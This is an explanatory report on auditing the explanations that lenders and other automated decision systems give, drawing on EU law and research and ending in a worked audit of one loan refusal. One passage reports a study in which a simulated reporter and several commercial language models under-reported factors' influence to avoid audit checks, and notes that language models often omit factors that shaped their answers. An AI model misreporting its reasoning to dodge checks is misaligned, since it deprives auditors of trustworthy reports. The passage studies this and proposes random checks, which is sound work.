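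| Features | Most people an accurate explanation can cover | Sample needed to get about 100 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 2 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 116 billion |

No lender has 116 billion applicants, but the example behind that number is unrealistic because real applicants don't lie on three spheres. With ten features, the outer sphere is only about one part in 360,000 larger than the middle one, so the model must reverse its decision over a tiny distance. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that common explanations of image classifiers also have tiny regions, but they infer this from how closely published heatmaps follow individual images and did not measure the regions. They expect audits to be feasible for tables with few features when the explanation method deliberately looks for large regions. Many credit models might meet these conditions.

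Their definition also excludes Shapley explanations, which have no region or rule. Most of the tools that Blattner and Spiess tested on refusals used SHAP, so the theorems don't directly apply to a large part of the market.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show that an explanation names the right cause. Suppose again that having a job and receiving wages always go together, and that the model uses only the wages. An explanation that names the job as the cause has a local loss of zero, because the auditor never sees a person with only one of them. More past decisions wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a few made-up applications with a job and no wages would, if the auditor could submit them.

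### Finding planted flaws with chosen queries

In November 2026, Liu and Yang published *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a blinded test of an auditor that could choose its queries. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death or "death or dependency" six months after a stroke. The models used 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The researchers then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

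- The predicted risk was too low for a subgroup containing between 6% and 13% of patients.
- An established risk factor, such as an irregular heartbeat, had its effect reversed.
- The risk jumped or dropped abruptly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The subgroup flaws lowered the log odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only predictions. Its instructions described these three kinds of problem but didn't mention that flaws had been planted.

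| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Runs on flawed models that found the planted flaw | 69 of 72 (96%) |
| Flawed models where all three runs found it | 23 of 24 |
| Runs on clean models that reported at least one problem | 21 of 24 |
| Checkable reports that failed the researchers' check | 655 of 1,089 (60%) |
| Checkable reports describing something not found in the model | 164 of 1,089 (15%) |

All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

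The 60% figure overstates how wrong the false reports were. The check required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log odds, and most reports that failed it described real effects that were smaller or applied only to some patients. However, Liu and Yang worked this out after seeing the results, and a hospital would still have many claims to sort through. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17 problems per run on the clean models. In 11 of those 24 runs, the researchers' program didn't find the first listed problem in the model, although it may have held for one narrow patient profile that GPT-6 Astra had tested. A hospital could check each claim with further queries, and should do so before asking the vendor to change anything.

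Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. They wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for, and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself, but it had also been told the three kinds of flaw. The test therefore doesn't show how well either would find a kind of flaw that wasn't specified in advance.

GPT-6 Astra described the models more accurately than it described the disease. Of the 601 unexpected relationships it listed from the clean models, only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

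### Why the two results are compatible

An auditor who can choose queries can test rare cases directly. One planted flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious, which changed the prediction for only 1% of patients. A random sample of 1,000 patients would include about ten affected patients, but GPT-6 Astra could submit any number of queries describing unconscious patients, and it found the flaw in all three runs.

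Liu and Yang's audit also had an easier task, since it had to find one large fault rather than estimate how many of a provider's explanations are accurate. The lower bound describes the hardest model for a given auditing method, whereas Liu and Yang planted large flaws in ordinary models.

An auditor who can choose queries still needs data about real people, because local loss is an average over the people who fall in a region. Bressan and colleagues prove that estimating such averages can take a lot of data even when the auditor already knows every decision the model would make. A regulator checking a lender's stated rules would therefore want records of the lender's applicants as well as permission to query its model.

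### What further access adds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor has less access than that. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most current third-party evaluations of frontier AI models have only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the higher levels of access, each of which helps with different causal questions.

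| Access | What the auditor can do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled cases only | Compare explanations with decisions | Do the stated rules fit past decisions? |
| Black-box | Submit chosen inputs | Which inputs does the output respond to? |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as output probabilities | How strongly does it respond? |
| White-box | Read and change weights and activations, or train the model further | Which internal parts carry the effect? |
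| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and internal test results | Which data or design choices produced the behaviour? |

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model can reveal a fault but seldom rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to users' political views. With queries alone, they can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If they also have white-box access, they can try to train a classifier to detect a user's politics from the model's activations. If every classifier they try fails, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to those politics, although the auditor may have built the classifiers badly.

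In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had a tool for running calculations and recovered the relationships planted in simulated clinical networks about equally well whether it could see the weights or only query the network. These networks had up to 38,401 weights but at most 20 inputs, and a few thousand queries can cover such a model fairly well. A language model has far too many possible prompts for that, so access to its internals probably helps an auditor more.

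An auditor who has the weights could also check Shapley explanations, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave out. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm that calculates a neural network's exact Shapley values, or guaranteed upper and lower bounds if it stops early. The auditor could compare these with the provider's figures, at least for networks small enough for the algorithm. The comparison would catch calculation errors but not a poor choice of value function.

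Providers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditor's code on the provider's own servers, or bringing auditors on site under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes matching the level of access to the risk, with black-box access and minimal information suitable for a minor update to an existing model, and grey-box access and substantial information for a significant jump in capability. The law determines whether an auditor can insist on any of this.

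### Proof that a lender ran the promised calculation

Cryptography can give applicants some assurance while the model stays secret. The *ExpProof* system uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. For a lender, it works as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the lender can't later find different weights that match it.
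2. An applicant sends their details and a random number. The lender combines this with a secret number it has already committed to, and the result determines which nearby cases LIME will use. Neither side can choose them.
3. The lender returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

In Yadav and colleagues' tests on small neural networks (two layers of 16 units), producing a proof with standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, so an applicant could check one on a phone. A large model would need much more work.

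A valid proof shows that the explanation is what LIME produces for the committed model, but not that the explanation is any good. When Blattner and Spiess tested LIME on complex credit models, it did little better than chance, so a lender could supply a valid proof for a nearly useless explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also doesn't show that the lender trained the model honestly.

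A lender might also make a claim about its explanations as a whole, for example that correcting the leading stated reason lowers the predicted risk for 95% of a set of generated applicants. Checking every case can take many model evaluations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which the model's owner runs most of the evaluations and the auditor verifies the claim with far fewer.

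### Checks that ignore the stated reasons

An auditor who can make only a few queries has to choose which factors to test. Suppose a hiring model outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how much each part of an application influenced its decision. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing the parts with the highest scores rewards under-reporting of influence.

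Suppose that changing the applicant's name would reverse the decision half the time, so the truthful report is 0.5. To check a report, the auditor changes the name three times and penalises the model by the squared difference between the report and the observed rate of reversals. The observed rate varies by chance, so a truthful report has an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083 per check. If the auditor never checks the name after a report of 0, that false report has no penalty, and the model is better off giving it. If the auditor is equally likely to check whatever the report, the false report has an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 per check, and the truthful report has the lower average penalty.

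Zhang and colleagues simulated a reporter that always maximised its score. When the auditor used the reports to choose which factors to check, the reporter reported 63% of factors truthfully and the rest as 0. When the auditor kept the same number of checks but assigned 10% of them regardless of the report, truthful reporting rose to about 98%. Adding a bonus for each reported factor led the reporter to exaggerate factors that had no influence.

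Five commercial language models made similar choices when the researchers spelled out the expected score for each report. They made those choices much less often when they had to work out the incentive themselves, so this is weak evidence that current models under-report to avoid checks. The recommendation doesn't depend on that evidence, because language models often leave out factors that changed their answers, and an auditor who tests only the stated reasons will never find the missing ones. The same applies to credit notices, where an auditor could reserve some queries to test randomly chosen factors that the notice doesn't mention.

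## What does the law require, and how is an audit carried out?

In the European Union, people's rights over automated decisions come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the GDPR permits such a decision, the person affected can usually contest the result, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

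Credit scores fit awkwardly into these rules because one company often calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a loan. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this as a broad reading of "decision". Under a narrow reading, the bureau could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

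### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation has to contain. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her and supplied a score, but that score showed very good credit standing.

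A Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false. It didn't need the agency's formula for this, only the explanation and the decision side by side. It then appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value

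The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check all this.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, however complicated the system is. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency also had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to her refusal.

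The Court added that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Maria's first lender, for example, could tell her that it would have approved her with savings of 7,500. A lender can make such a statement accurately without a causal model of her life, because it concerns only the entries on her form. The Court didn't specify which changes the company must describe or who chooses them, so Maria's lender could instead tell her that it would have approved her with an income of 42,500.

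A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Under the judgment, a court or authority gets the material to verify an explanation, but the person affected might not.

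### Newer European rights

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers significant decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose application a loan officer refused after looking at a score.

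It is less clear when the right takes effect. Article 86 falls under the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change this, but it moved the start of the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Because the right depends on that classification, it probably has little practical effect before then, although the regulation doesn't state this and a court could disagree. Even after that date, the Act covers a system already in use only if its design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A lender that keeps its existing system's design may therefore have no duty to provide explanations under Article 86 for years.

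According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, the right to explanation under Article 86 will probably remain secondary to the GDPR's, partly because it covers only high-risk systems. But the European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

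The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, lets borrowers ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. These rights apply even if the assessment is only partly automated. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

### Understanding a decision and contesting it

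An explanation can be accurate and still give the applicant no way to show that the decision was wrong. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They know why they were turned down, but they can't check the score, compare their treatment with other people's or try different inputs. Stewart argues that laws have concentrated on explanation and neglected the evidence needed to challenge a decision. US credit notices, for example, name the factors behind a decision but don't let the applicant test them.

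Stewart supports the argument with 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. Among resolved cases, people with at least partial access to evidence about the algorithm succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for those without access.

These figures are weak evidence of how much access helps. The sample included regulators' actions that had ended in a consent decree, a substantial settlement or a formal finding, which are mostly successes by definition. Stewart also counted borderline claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong case could put someone in the "access" group. One person did all the coding, and the number of people without access who lost is ten in one table and 12 in another. Stewart acknowledges large selection effects and makes no causal claim. The case for letting people test decisions is instead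 about fairness, because someone without evidence can lose even with a strong complaint.

#### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues make the distinction more precise. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants to know how to change the next one, whereas someone who contests it believes it was wrong by the lender's own standards, for example because they would have repaid the loan.

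Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved someone with the same details and €50 more income. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the hypothetical approval rather than the real refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model's decision rarely changes. Even if the applicant's intuitions about how a sensible model behaves are correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, which is true of most models.

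They propose three better grounds for reversing a decision:

- The lender had wrong data about the applicant, and its model would have approved her with the right data.
- Equally good models disagree about her.
- She has relevant evidence that the model didn't consider. A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce early drafts, for instance.

For the second ground, suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, changing only choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. At least 30% of the models are wrong about her, because 70 are wrong if approval is correct and 30 are wrong if refusal is correct. The disagreement shows that the decision depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to look at the file. It doesn't mean that the refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, every model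 that refused her is right.

#### A right to ask "what if?"

Stewart's remedy is a right to test the decision with altered inputs. After an unfavourable decision, the person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the same model and could submit up to 50 altered applications. The company would return scores but not the model's internals. Any of four results would be grounds for an appeal:

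- A change that shouldn't matter moves the person across the acceptance threshold.
- It moves their ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves their ranking by more than five points when they are already close to the threshold.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though the appeal wouldn't automatically succeed.

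The changed detail must be one that shouldn't matter, because a higher income would get almost any refused applicant over the threshold. Stewart wants regulators to define the permitted changes for each field. If the model's output is partly random, the person should also repeat any test that gives a striking result. Changing a graduation year but not the jobs listed since 1991 makes the CV inconsistent, and that inconsistency could itself affect the score.

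A company could also detect test queries and answer them differently, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones.

#### In defence of counterfactuals

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that counterfactual explanations can sometimes provide enough evidence of discrimination to start a review of a decision. For example, if a model would have offered a man an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds to demand a review. They treat whether such evidence is strong enough to overturn the decision as a separate question, which they do not address.

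This is compatible with the proofs about nearby errors, which concern predictions that are wrong by the lender's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside. When the complaint is that the decision depended on race, the counterfactual is direct evidence that it did, even if the model predicted repayment perfectly.

But several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, so a company that supplies only one can choose a harmless one. The smallest change that would reverse the refusal may be an extra year of experience. The change that reveals discrimination may also involve more than one characteristic. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject a woman if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. With k yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes, so Stewart's limit of 50 queries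 would cover all 31 combinations for five characteristics but not all 63 for six.

For other kinds of mistake, counterfactuals are inefficient. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because it recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. She will discover the error if the explanation happens to include a ratio below which she would have been approved, and she knows that hers is already lower. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her the record.

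Huang and Grote want people to choose their own queries, with help from a case worker. Their example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. Behm knew about his condition, but might not have realised that it could affect the test. A case worker who had seen similar complaints could have suggested checking this. Such help would cost more than an automatic letter, and Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is reasonable.

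### What is known about working practice

CK's case is unusual because a court compared an explanation with the decision it was supposed to explain, and published its findings. Researchers carried out most of the detailed public checks described so far. Blattner and Spiess had to build their own credit models to test commercial explanation tools, and the TikTok study used accounts that the researchers controlled.

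Legal cases show more about who gets evidence than about how anyone checks explanations. In Stewart's sample, government agencies and other well-resourced claimants obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. For example, the US employment regulator won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after examining the outputs of the company's hiring software for many applicants and finding that it filtered out older people. By contrast, Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not find out how the risk-scoring tool COMPAS had weighted his answers, and the state's supreme court upheld the use of his score in sentencing.

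There is little evidence on auditors' daily work. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues was small and included researchers, so it can't show how lenders' auditors work. The review of published audits found few external, independent auditors, but unpublished audits may be different. US bank examiners' findings are generally confidential, so regulators could be checking credit explanations regularly with little public record of it. None of this evidence establishes how often a firm tests its explanations before sending them, or what it does when one fails.

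### An audit of one loan refusal

An auditor can combine tests that researchers have mostly used separately. The example below applies them to a single refusal, with invented numbers.

Nadia has a credit card with a €10,000 limit and is using 90% of it. She has €6,000 in savings, has been in her job for two years, has three recent credit enquiries on file, and applied through a comparison website. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 20%. Its model is

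risk (%) = 5.5 + 0.2 × card use (%) − 0.5 × savings (€ thousands) − years in job + 1.5 × enquiries + 4 if through a website

which gives Nadia a risk of 27%. The lender tells her that the main reasons are high card use and a short time in her job, and that reducing her card use to 50% would get her approved. The auditor can query the model but can't see the formula.

#### State the claim and its assumptions

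The lender's message contains three possible claims, and the auditor writes them down separately:

- Compared with the average applicant, card use and time in the job added the most to Nadia's risk.
- If her form had said 50% card use, the model would have approved her.
- If she pays her card down to 50%, the lender will approve her.

The lender may have meant only the second claim, but Nadia will probably understand the third.

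Next, the auditor lists what each claim assumes. The first two need only the right data and the model version that made the decision. The third also assumes that paying down the card changes nothing else on the form, and that the lender will still be using the same model. The audit doesn't need to test whether high card use causes people to default, because none of the claims is about that.

#### Reproduce the explanation

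The auditor first asks Nadia to confirm the data, since an error there could settle the matter at once. The auditor then runs the stored model version and gets a risk of 27%, which means a refusal. CK's explanation failed this check. The auditor then recalculates the attributions using the lender's own reference point, the average applicant, whose risk is 11.1%.

| Input | Nadia | Average applicant | Contribution to the gap (points) | Risk after changing only this input |
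|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 90% | 40% | 10 | **17%** |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 3 | 24% |
| Enquiries | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 25.5% |
| Savings | €6,000 | €8,000 | 1 | 26% |
| Applied through a website | Yes | 90% did | 0.4 | 23% |

The fourth column confirms the lender's two reasons. If it hadn't, the auditor would have looked for a mistake in the software or in the step that turns features into phrases.

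#### Change the named and unnamed inputs

For the last column, the auditor changed one input at a time to the average value, or to "no" for the website. Changing card use reverses the decision. Changing the time in the job lowers the risk by three points, which is not enough to reverse it. A further query with card use at 50% gives a risk of 19%, so the claim about the form is true.

Applying through a website raises Nadia's risk by four points, more than the second reason on the notice does. Its contribution is only 0.4 points because nine in ten applicants use a website, so Nadia differs little from the average in this respect. The notice is accurate for the comparison the lender chose, but an auditor who tested only the named factors would have missed this penalty. Changing both how Nadia applied and her time in the job lowers her risk to 20%, which is low enough to pass. With hundreds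 of inputs, the auditor couldn't test every pair of changes, but she could test each change on its own and a random sample of pairs.

#### Vary the causal graph and the reference

To reach 50%, Nadia has to pay off €4,000. The effect on her application depends on where the money comes from.

| Source of the €4,000 | Other change to the form | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings | None | 19% | Approve |
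| Savings | Savings fall to €2,000 | 21% | Refuse |
| A new loan | One more enquiry | 20.5% | Refuse |

So the lender's advice fails for two of the three sources, although its statement about the form was correct. A target of 40% would work for all three, with risks of 17%, 19.5% and 18.5%. These results depend on the auditor having thought of every relevant link. If the new loan also made Nadia appear less stable in some way that the form records, the 18.5% figure would be too low.

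The auditor then changes the reference from the average applicant to the average of those who narrowly passed. On average, this group uses 70% of their card limits and has €5,000 in savings, three years in their jobs and one enquiry, and 90% of them came through a website. Card use still contributes the most, at four points, but enquiries now contribute three and time in the job only one. The main reason is therefore the same with both references, but the second reason changes.

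#### Retrain the model

For this step, the auditor needs the lender to retrain the model 20 times with different random seeds. Of the 20 new models, 17 refuse Nadia. Card use is the leading reason in all 17, but only 11 of them approve her when the figure on the form is reduced to 50%. The lender should therefore tell Nadia that its advice may no longer work after the next model update.

Three of the 20 models approve her, so by Freiesleben and colleagues' argument at least 15% of them are wrong about her. That supports asking a loan officer to review the refusal, but it isn't enough to overturn it.

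#### Plant a cause

The lender's notices leave out the website penalty, so the auditor tests what else they omit. The auditor has the lender train two copies of the model on altered data, each with an artificial six-point penalty for a feature that Nadia has. Nadia shares the feature with 90% of applicants in one copy's training data and 10% in the other's.

If the copies learn the penalty exactly, the lender's method gives it 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 points in the first copy and 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 in the second. The penalty would be listed second on Nadia's notice if the feature were rare, but would not appear if it were common. A factor's absence from these notices is therefore very weak evidence that the model doesn't penalise most applicants for it.

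#### Report what was not tested

The auditor's report should give the result for each claim, the access she had and the number of queries she made. It should also list the questions she left open:

- Why do applicants from websites get a higher predicted risk? They might have applied after refusals elsewhere, or the data might be wrong.
- Does the website stand in for a protected characteristic, such as age?
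- Would three or more changes together reveal another important factor?
- Did the lender retrain its models in the way it said it did?
- How often are other applicants' notices misleading?

The last question needs more refusals, which the auditor should choose at random.
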